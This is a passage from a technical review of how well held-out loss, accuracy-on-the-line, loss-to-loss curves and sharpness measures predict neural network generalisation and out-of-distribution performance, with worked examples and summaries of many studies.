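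Dziugaite and colleagues also give an example of a measure that predicts generalisation without causing it. A linear classifier sorts inputs by which side of a boundary they fall on. Multiplying all its weights by ten doesn't move the boundary, so its error stays the same, but any bound on the error that grows with the size of the weights gets worse. The size of the weights may still predict error among classifiers trained by the same method, because it reflects how hard the data were to separate.

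Later work found much the same in deep networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate, which barely affected the test error. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 0.1 and showed no steady trend as they added training data. With a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and fell about ten-thousandfold. The same change also reversed the path norm's trend as they mislabelled more of the training images.

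Zhang and Louis also proved that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two different training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step. The weights can still end up orders of magnitude larger under one schedule than under the other. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will then give different values to two networks that behave identically.

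### Predicting the gap on corrupted images

These studies all tested networks on new images from the training distribution. Nakai and colleagues tested whether the measures still work under distribution shift. The first version of their paper, *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, also covered pre-trained networks on natural shifts between image collections. On those shifts, the strongest measures, including sharpness, correlated with the gap in the opposite direction. The latest version, which has a new title, tests only networks trained on CIFAR-10, and only on altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test images.

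They trained three convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier: a simple three-layer network, Network in Network, and ResNetV2-32. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, plus depth and width for Network in Network, and completed 12,975 runs. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted copies of test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly perturbed ones. The changes to the images don't alter the correct labels, so this is covariate shift. The quantity to be predicted was training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images, which equals the generalisation gap plus the drop in accuracy caused by the shift.

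The correlations were weak. Averaged over the three networks, the highest Ψ was 0.21 on the corrupted images and 0.29 on the perturbed ones, both for versions of sharpness. Some measures, such as the input gradient, did better under shift than on ordinary test images. The input gradient is how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image. Its Ψ was −0.03 for the ordinary gap and 0.18 on the corrupted images, which makes sense because corruption changes the image.

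When Nakai and colleagues removed training accuracy from the target and used only the shift drop, the highest Ψ fell to 0.15 and 0.22. The measures had therefore been partly predicting the ordinary generalisation gap.

The measures were also unreliable for choosing a learning rate. For Network in Network models on corrupted images, many had a mean sign error close to 0.5 or worse when only the learning rate varied, but did better when only weight decay varied. This matters because the learning rate is one of the first things developers tune.

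Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose a network. They divided the runs into 26 sets, each with one type of network, one hyperparameter sweep and one kind of altered image, and computed the normalised regret of each choice. Their main analysis left out every run with a training loss above 0.01. The table shows the results with and without this filter; 95% intervals are in brackets.

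| How the network was chosen | Regret with filter | Regret without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness × distance from starting weights | 0.132 (0.084–0.188) | 0.071 (0.038–0.114) |
| Input gradient | 0.135 (0.088–0.189) | 0.144 (0.060–0.253) |
| Sharpness | 0.144 (0.097–0.196) | 0.243 (0.150–0.343) |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 (0.111–0.255) | 0.300 (0.210–0.398) |
| Training loss | 0.195 (0.122–0.275) | 0.292 (0.196–0.395) |
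| At random | 0.394 (0.360–0.426) | 0.478 (0.424–0.530) |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 (0.302–0.573) | 0.370 (0.276–0.467) |

With the filter, the three best measures clearly beat random choice, but their advantage over clean validation accuracy is small and the intervals overlap widely. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because every method chose from the same sets. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show, because they don't account for some sets sharing runs. Sharpness times distance and clean validation accuracy each picked a network from the best fifth of the set 58% of the time.

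The filter is a problem because Nakai and colleagues did not specify it before the analysis, and it removes about a quarter of the runs. Without it, sharpness times distance looks far better than clean validation accuracy, with a regret of 0.071 against 0.300, while plain sharpness gets worse. This larger lead is probably misleading, though. The filter removes networks that fitted their training data poorly, and these can have a small gap just because their training accuracy is low. Selecting by clean validation accuracy tends to avoid such networks, which raises its regret on this target even where the selected network is more accurate.

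Low regret throughout the table therefore means a small gap, not high accuracy on the altered images. The poor result for validation loss, for example, applies only to the gap and does not show that validation loss is a bad guide to accuracy under shift.

The ranking of measures also changed with the details of the experiment. The five best measures at the mildest level of corruption were all different from the five best at the next, though each list is based on only four or five sets. Closely related measures could also differ widely. With the filter, the 12 measures that Nakai and colleagues group under sharpness had regrets from 0.132 to 0.659. Their average regret of 0.291 was no better than the 0.283 average for simple training and validation scores. It is therefore too broad to say that sharpness predicts robustness.

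Nakai and colleagues also used labelled results from one kind of altered image to choose a measure for the other. The chosen measure had a regret of 0.196 on the perturbed images and 0.274 on the corrupted ones. This was better than choosing at random, but no better than choosing from clean results, which gave 0.159 and 0.207. Both kinds of image contained the same type of noise in this test, so measures should transfer between them more easily than between most shifts.

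### Why the results may not carry over to language models

Nakai and colleagues explicitly exclude transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, from their conclusions, along with natural shifts, larger datasets and modern training methods. Their results also give some reason for caution. Of the three networks, only ResNetV2-32 has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and which transformers also use. On that network, most families of measures had an average regret between 0.31 and 0.39, compared with 0.36 for random choice.

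The gap is also a less useful target for language models, because their training errors differ from model to model. Someone choosing between language models usually has to compare different sizes, training data and post-training, whereas the models in these experiments differed mainly in settings such as learning rate and dropout. Depth and width are the closest of these settings to model size, and Dziugaite and colleagues found their effects especially hard to predict. The distribution shifts also differ. Noise in a photograph is a little like typos in a prompt, but much less like a new language or a request spread over several messages.

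The failures are more relevant to language models than the successes. They disprove any claim that one of these measures tracks generalisation in every kind of neural network, so recommending a measure for transformers requires evidence from transformers. Sharpness did well on small image classifiers, which is a reason to test it on language models but is little evidence of how well it will do there. Studies of language models, such as Yang and colleagues' comparison of 28 measures, provide more direct evidence.

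## Held-out loss and accuracy as predictors

The simplest way to predict how a model will do on new data is to test it on held-out data from its training distribution. Developers compute this score anyway, and it reflects every part of the OOD error except the shift drop, since it includes both the training error and the generalisation gap. Any other measure is therefore useful only if it predicts OOD performance better than the held-out score does, or improves the prediction when combined with it.

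### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ID and OOD accuracy for more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. They also applied the probit transform to both accuracies, which spreads out values close to 0% and 100%. It converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. With Φ⁻¹ for this transform, the points often lay close to a straight line:

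Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

The fit was often very close. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, optimiser settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

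Suppose that a = −0.5 and b = 1. The line then predicts:

| ID accuracy (%) | Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) | Φ⁻¹ minus 0.5 | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Shift drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63 | 17 |
| 90 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78 | 12 |
| 95 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87 | 8 |

The shift drop halves from the first model to the last, although all three are on the same line. A small drop may therefore show only that a model is more accurate overall.

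**Effective robustness** corrects for this. It is a model's height above the line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy

In the example, a model with 90% ID and 82% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 4 points. A model with 95% ID and 87% OOD accuracy has none, although it gets more OOD questions right. Effective robustness is therefore more useful for judging methods and measures than for choosing a model. A measure that only tracks ID accuracy will predict OOD accuracy well wherever the linear relationship holds, but it can't identify which models are above the line.

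Estimating a and b requires testing at least a few models on labelled OOD data, though agreement between models on unlabelled data can sometimes replace the labels.

There is similar evidence for language. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models' average score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores hardly fell, so the new questions were probably not much harder. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on 16 datasets, and almost all did worse under distribution shift.

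### Where the line fails

On some shifts, ID accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* tested models that detect tumours in tissue images, using images from a new hospital as the OOD test. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on these images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was also weaker when the shift consisted of random noise added to CIFAR-10 images.

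Pre-training can also change the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. When models identified animals in photos from new camera locations, those pre-trained on other images followed one trend (R² = 0.881) and those trained from scratch followed another (R² = 0.536).

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, and gave some of the images wrong labels. Higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy once the models had fitted the wrong labels too, but with higher OOD accuracy if training stopped before then. This reversal is a bigger risk in fine-tuning, where a model may see a small, noisy dataset many times, than in pre-training on a huge one.

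How well ID accuracy predicts the ranking of language models depends on the test. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on SNLI. Kendall's rank correlation between the models' average scores on SNLI and their average scores on other tests is 0.81 for MNLI, 0.71 for RTE and 0.43 for SciTail, but −0.05 for WNLI and −0.14 for PAWS. The four OPT models score close to 50% on both WNLI and PAWS whatever their ID accuracy, so much of their order there is noise. ID accuracy still predicts the ranking poorly on those tests, because OLMo 2 7B beats every OPT model on both despite its lower ID accuracy.

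Boglioni and colleagues correlated residuals measured across checkpoints of one model. These residuals are a form of effective robustness, so effective robustness on one test may not carry over to another.

### Predicting one loss from another

Because a small language model's loss can improve while its accuracy stays at chance, many researchers use loss both as the predictor and as the measure of the performance they want to predict.

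Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a shifted power law links a model's loss on its training data to its loss on other data:

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on datasets x and y. E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses, the lowest that scaling could reach on each dataset with the given pre-training data. K and κ set the steepness and curvature. If E_x = 2, E_y = 3, K = 1.5 and κ = 0.8, a model with a loss of 3 on x has a predicted loss of 4.5 on y. Lowering the loss on x to 2.5 lowers the predicted loss on y to 3.86.

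Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested how general this relation is and what changes it. For each configuration they usually collected 200 to 800 checkpoints, and they fitted the curve in two steps:

1. For each dataset, fit the loss as a function of the number of weights N and training tokens D: L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β. This gives the irreducible loss E.
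2. Put E_x and E_y into the shifted power law and fit K and κ.

The loss on a test question was the loss on its right answer, given the question. The curves fitted well across architectures and datasets, except for some checkpoints with high loss, mostly from early in training. They fitted even where accuracy was uninformative. For example, Mamba, whose architecture differs greatly from a transformer's, never beat chance on the harder set of ARC science questions, but its loss on the right answers still followed the curve.

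### Pre-training data move the curve most

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time and measured how far the curve moved. They used over 6,000 checkpoints from Llama and Mamba models that they trained themselves, with 59 to 420 million weights, and from published models with up to 20 billion. Their pre-training sets were C4 (general web text), FineWeb-Edu (web text selected for educational value) and the Pile (a mixture of sources).

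They compared the changes by the area between the old and new curves over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte of text. Changing the pre-training data gave an area of 0.22, or an average distance of 0.11 bits per byte between the curves. Changes to the architecture, optimiser settings, model size and context length each gave 0.02, and changing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, gave 0.01.

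The pattern is also visible in individual models. These have about 420 million weights and had seen about 8 billion tokens:

| Pre-training data | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same source | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
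| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 both have an average loss of 3.58 on text, but their average losses on the test tasks differ by 0.74. Most of this difference comes from MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model's loss is 2.24 and the C4 model's is 5.33. The C4 model does slightly better on two of the five tasks, HellaSwag and PIQA. The training data therefore affect which tasks a model is good at, as well as its average loss across them.

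Models with equal loss on the same data have similar but not identical test losses. The test losses of the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.16 on average and by 0.46 on the easier ARC questions.

The evidence that the optimiser doesn't matter is narrow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two learning rates, two strengths of weight decay and two learning-rate schedules. They also tried both Adam and AdamW, but left out the Adam runs because most failed to converge. They accept that a very different way of training could move the curve.

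### From loss to benchmark accuracy

Users usually care about accuracy, and predicting it from loss adds further uncertainty. Some studies find that loss predicts accuracy well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the signal between layers. On several tasks, models of both designs followed the same trend from loss to accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that a single curve related loss to accuracy across model sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data.

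*Small-Scale Experiments* warns that the relation breaks when the pre-training data change. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show how in an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, which re-examined results on models pre-trained on C4 or RedPajama, another large text collection. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on a collection of computer code. RedPajama contains code, which probably lowers its models' loss on code without helping them much on CoQA. Held-out loss is therefore a poor way to compare models with different pre-training data, unless the held-out text resembles the task.

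Even with suitable text, accuracy on many tasks does not follow a simple curve as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the others, it was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, fell as the loss improved, or jumped suddenly. Some of these failures may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but did in another group that covered a wider range of losses.

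Average loss is an imperfect predictor of accuracy partly because it doesn't show which tokens the model predicts better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the error of the usual curves based on average loss. The individual losses on held-out text therefore contain information about later performance that their average leaves out.

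### Equal loss, unequal scores

Several studies found different scores among models with similar losses, even with the same pre-training data:

- **Architecture.** *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained a wide model with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256 on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.
- **Weight decay.** *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pre-training. Lower loss usually went with better downstream performance, but in three of five groups some models with lower loss did worse.
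- **Learning rate.** Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found that at equal training loss, models did better on GSM8K with a constant learning rate than with one that gradually fell.
- **Model size.** Xu and colleagues also found that smaller models could beat larger ones at the same loss on C-Eval, an exam benchmark. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two OLMo models. Checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight model from late in training typically beat earlier checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model with the same loss.

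A small model needs more training steps to reach a given loss, which may explain both results on size. Those results can be consistent with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that size hardly changes the curve, because that finding is about loss on the right answers, and accuracy can differ even when this loss is nearly the same.

The largest differences come from an optimiser built to produce them. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted weights that suit every source of training data at once, instead of only minimising the average loss. One sign of such weights is high gradient similarity, which means that different batches of data would change the weights in similar ways. Nexus updates a copy of the model on several batches, one after another, then passes the total change in the copy's weights to an ordinary optimiser as if it were a gradient. Because each update starts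 from the weights left by the previous one, the total change includes a small push towards higher gradient similarity.

The size of the copy's steps controls the strength of this push. These are the results for models with 3 billion weights:

| Training | Gradient similarity between training and OOD data | Held-out pre-training loss | Average benchmark accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW alone | 0.223 | 1.606 | 37.1 |
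| Nexus, step 0.01 | 0.225 | 1.598 | 38.2 |
| Nexus, step 0.04 | 0.288 | 1.600 | 39.5 |
| Nexus, step 0.10 | 0.304 | 1.602 | 40.2 |
| Nexus, step 0.40 | 0.351 | 1.622 | 37.7 |

With a step of 0.10, accuracy rose by about 3 points while the loss fell by only 0.004. Another optimiser, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. This is good evidence that the optimiser can affect accuracy even when the loss is nearly equal. In the last row, gradient similarity kept rising while accuracy fell, which shows its limits as a training target.

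The 15-point gain on GSM8K is less certain. Accuracy rose from 44% to 59% in the 3-billion-weight model but only from 18% to 20% in the 1-billion-weight model, even though the loss on the GSM8K answers fell by almost the same amount in both (0.032 and 0.033). Much of the larger gain may therefore come from chance or from many problems having been near the threshold of success. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 32.8% to 29.6%. Models with equal loss can differ in flatness, which some researchers use to explain differences in their performance.

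### Why test loss cannot settle OOD behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that equal test loss leaves some behaviour undetermined even in principle. Their clearest example is a small transformer trained on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Every such string obeys two rules:

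1. It has as many a's as b's.
2. No a comes after a b.

The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training distribution. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's, which gives "abaabb". Reizinger and colleagues call this "rule extrapolation".

The test loss is an average over strings x, weighted by how often each occurs:

test loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

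Here p(x) is the true probability of a string and q(x) is the model's. Any string that starts with "abaa" has p(x) = 0, so how a model continues that prefix does not affect the test loss. Two models can have the lowest possible loss and still continue such prompts in completely different ways.

Models given ordinary training followed the first rule on 43.7% of these OOD prompts, averaged over 20 runs. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with extra examples that encouraged rule extrapolation and another with examples that discouraged it. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the rule at widely different rates.

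Almost no prompt has a probability of exactly zero in web text, so Reizinger and colleagues also prove a weaker result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Using a simplified model of text, they show that however small the allowed difference in test loss, a language model can stay within it and still fail to learn from a sufficiently long prompt. The proof changes the model's predictions only on a few very rare sequences, so the average loss barely changes.

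These results do not show how often ordinary training leads to bad OOD behaviour, because the proof uses a hand-constructed model and the experiment uses extra training data to make the models differ.

### Sudden changes during pre-training

Ordinary pre-training can also produce large changes in behaviour while the loss looks stable. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested many checkpoints of two open model families, Olmo 3 and Apertus, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026). Each test includes a shortcut that leads to a wrong answer. In one, the prompt contains 32 simple sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence, such as 68 − 62. A model that does the arithmetic answers 6, and one that continues the pattern answers 33.

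On this test, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings occurred on tests with reversed labels, surprising facts and trick questions. Larger models avoided the shortcuts more often, but their scores still swung on harder tests.

Wen and colleagues checked several simpler explanations:

- **Noise in the evaluation.** They averaged results over four random choices of examples and mostly compared the probabilities of set answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a failure. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable across the same checkpoints.
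- **The choice of metric.** Accuracy can jump when a probability crosses a threshold. The swings remained when they used the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.
- **Jitter from single updates.** One further training step hardly changed the model's answers, even with a high learning rate.
- **Fluctuation around a good average.** Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

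These checks make it unlikely that the swings are measurement error. The model's scores on ordinary mathematics problems stayed stable, so the swings don't mean that it forgot how to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens. Every question in the test sets the same two strategies against each other in the same way, so a modest change in the balance between them can flip most of the answers together. Such prompts are rare in ordinary text, so the change has little effect on the average loss.

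The swings are also fairly specific to each test. With reversed labels, the correlation across checkpoints between scores on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between scores on sentiment and topic tests was close to zero. A single such test therefore cannot show that a checkpoint generalises well overall.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA and the second 29.8%. They also tested the checkpoints against prefilling attacks after general fine-tuning that included some safety examples. In these attacks, an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The first checkpoint's robustness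 score was 53%, and the second's was 21%.

A comparison of two checkpoints is weak evidence for a selection method. Even if the tests had no predictive value, the checkpoint with the higher test scores would perform better about half the time. The attack result is a second success, but not an independent one, because it concerns the same pair. The GPQA difference is also fairly small given the size of the benchmark, which has 448 questions in its main set and 198 in its hardest subset. If the two checkpoints' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points for the main set and 5 for the subset.

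Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned other checkpoints from around these two, as well as the final ones from pre-training and mid-training. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens still did best. This strengthens the case that it was a good starting point and that the last checkpoint is not always the best. It is weaker evidence for the tests, which also need to rank the other checkpoints correctly. The method may be least useful for typical checkpoints, whose results differ from test to test. A better trial would fine-tune a larger set of checkpoints, chosen without looking at their test scores, and compute the rank correlation between those scores and later performance, though this would take a lot of compute for models of this size.

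Several other generalisation measures did poorly on the same tests. Wen and colleagues computed measures of complexity and gradient similarity from the model's activations (its internal signals) and gradients, and correlated them with test performance across checkpoints. They repeated this for every layer and kept the best one. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure reached about 0.4 when its layer was chosen in the same way. A measure could also have a strong positive correlation at one layer and a strong negative one at another.

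They also tried to control the swings through the training data. They identified data from the original run that had improved or worsened performance on the sums test, then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on each selection. Performance became more stable and moved in the intended direction, whereas it kept swinging when the data was chosen at random. The experiment shows that the choice of data can steer performance on the sums test. However, because they used the same test to choose the data and measure the result, it does not show whether the model also does better on other shifted data.

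## Flatness of the loss as a predictor

Two models with the same held-out loss can differ in flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Many researchers expect flatter models to generalise better, and sharpness, the opposite of flatness, was among the best predictors of generalisation in small image classifiers. In language models, flatness has sometimes predicted how well a model learns a further task or keeps its earlier abilities. There is much less evidence that it predicts accuracy under distribution shift.

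### Three measures of sharpness

Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w, and let δ be a change to the weights. **Worst-case sharpness** is the largest rise in loss that a change of length ρ or less can cause:

worst-case sharpness = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of [L(w + δ) − L(w)]

The other two measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. The **largest Hessian eigenvalue**, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The **Hessian trace**, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, adds up the curvature over all the weights. At a minimum, and for small ρ, these are related to rises in the loss:

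worst-case sharpness ≈ (ρ²/2) × λ_max

average rise under random noise ≈ (ρ²/2) × trace

The noise here has a standard deviation of ρ on each weight.

Suppose two models have two weights each. If the weights move by a and b from the minimum, model A's loss rises by 4a² + b² and model B's by 3a² + 3b². With ρ = 0.1:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 8 | 6 |
| Worst-case rise | 0.04 | 0.03 |
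| Trace | 10 | 12 |
| Average rise under noise | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The average is above the worst case because noise on both weights often adds up to a change longer than 0.1. Model A is sharper when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but model B is sharper when measured by the trace, so two papers that both measure "sharpness" can rank the same models differently.

The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to write out, so researchers use estimates. *TuneAhead* (2026), which presents a method for predicting fine-tuning results, describes estimates of the Hessian's trace as unstable and too computationally demanding for large language models, so it adds random noise to the weights and averages the rise in loss. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces "critical sharpness", which needs fewer than ten forward passes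 (runs of the model on data), and applies it to models with 7 billion weights.

### Why flat solutions might generalise

The usual argument for flatness is that test data give a slightly different loss from training data. Suppose the test loss has the same shape as the training loss, but its minimum has moved by 0.1 along one weight. The test loss at the training minimum is then ½ × curvature × 0.1² above its lowest value. That is 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 0.04 if it is 8, so the increase is smaller for the flatter model. An older argument is that the weights of a flat solution need less precision to write down, which makes the model simpler and should make it overfit less.

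The first argument assumes that the test loss is a slightly moved copy of the training loss. This is plausible for new ID data, but a distribution shift can also change the shape of the loss. For example, if the training data rarely contain the feature a weight controls, the training loss may be nearly flat in that weight's direction, yet the weight may determine most answers on data where the feature is common. *A Scalable Measure* partly addresses this with a second quantity, relative critical sharpness. It measures the curvature of one loss, such as the loss on pre-training text, along the direction in which training on another dataset moves the weights. Computing it requires data from both distributions.

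Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that language models see so much text in pre-training that their loss on it is close to their loss on new text from the same source. Flatness can therefore do little to reduce the difference between the two losses. If flatness matters in pre-training, it must be for another reason, such as flat solutions containing more reusable features.

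### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that a network can become much sharper without any change in what it computes. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers:

output = θ₂ × max(0, θ₁ × x)

Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and a correct output of 1, and the loss is the squared error. For positive θ₁ the loss is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², so any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. At such a minimum, the Hessian has diagonal entries 2θ₂² and 2θ₁², and its off-diagonal entries are 2. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(θ₁² + θ₂²), so the larger eigenvalue equals the trace.

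| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Output | Largest eigenvalue and trace | Worst-case rise for ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | max(0, x) | 4 | 0.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | max(0, x) | 200.02 | 1.00 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, but one is 50 times sharper by the Hessian measures. Its worst-case sharpness is also much higher, because a change of 0.1 is enough to set its second weight to zero or double it.

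Dinh and colleagues proved that, in networks of this type, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has a counterpart with identical outputs and an arbitrarily large Hessian eigenvalue. A good solution therefore doesn't have to be flat. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training ever produces such lopsided weights, and sharpness could still be a good predictor among networks trained in similar ways. Zhang and Louis found that settings such as the learning rate can change the scale of the weights by orders of magnitude, so sharpness is more likely to mislead when training settings differ.

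### Adjusting sharpness for scale

**Adaptive sharpness** is a reply to this objection. It limits each change relative to the size of the weight, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1:

adaptive sharpness = max over ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ of [L(w + δ) − L(w)]

For small ρ at a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. In the example, all four entries become 2 for both networks, so both have a largest eigenvalue of 4.

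This removes Dinh and colleagues' counterexample, but rescaling is only one of the ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. Attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, multiply two weight matrices together. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by a matching inverse leaves the product unchanged, and adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for most such changes. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) proposes "geodesic sharpness", which treats all these equivalent weights as a single point, and reports that this measure correlates strongly with generalisation in transformers that classify text and images. Generalisation here means performance on held-out data, so the result is not evidence about distribution shift.

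The right definition of sharpness also depends on the data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable adjustment for scale, average sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Coefficients of (3, 0, 0) have a lower average sharpness than (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), at 3 against 4.5, but a higher worst-case sharpness, at 3 against 1.5. The first set is likely to generalise better if only a few inputs affect the answer, and the second if they all do, so average sharpness is the better predictor in the first case and worst-case sharpness in the second.

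### When the flattest solution generalises

Small changes to the network can also affect how well flatness predicts performance. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer networks on a simple task. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two entries. The table covers networks that fit their training data perfectly, and uses the Hessian trace to measure sharpness. The last column refers to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat solutions.

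| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a neuron's input. With bias terms, a network can memorise the training set by devoting one neuron to each example and making it inactive for every other input, so that the network outputs 0 for anything outside the training set. Wen, Li and Ma proved that the trace can't fall below a limit that depends only on the training examples, and that this memorising network reaches the limit. A network that computes the right product for every input also reaches it, so the two are equally flat by this measure.

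The proof of the positive result for networks without bias terms requires enough training examples, and the proof for batch normalisation requires a specially structured training set. The last row is the most relevant to language models, since transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals. In that case, SAM found a solution that generalised even though equally flat ones do not, so low sharpness alone can't explain its success.

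### Equal pre-training loss, different flatness

Liu and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that flatness matters in language models. They wanted to compare models with the same pre-training loss, preferably the minimum, but nobody knows the minimum for real text. They therefore generated data from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step), and OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could compute the minimum loss and train models until they came close to it. Most of the models were transformers like BERT, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one.

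They then varied flatness while holding the loss nearly constant:

- **Longer training.** They kept training after the loss had levelled off. The Hessian trace continued to fall, and accuracy on later tasks rose by 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 on the hidden Markov data.
- **A harmful objective.** They trained one model with an extra objective designed to damage later performance without raising the loss. Both this model and an ordinary one had 235 million weights and a loss of 3.20. The ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, against 19.3 and 50.2% for the other.
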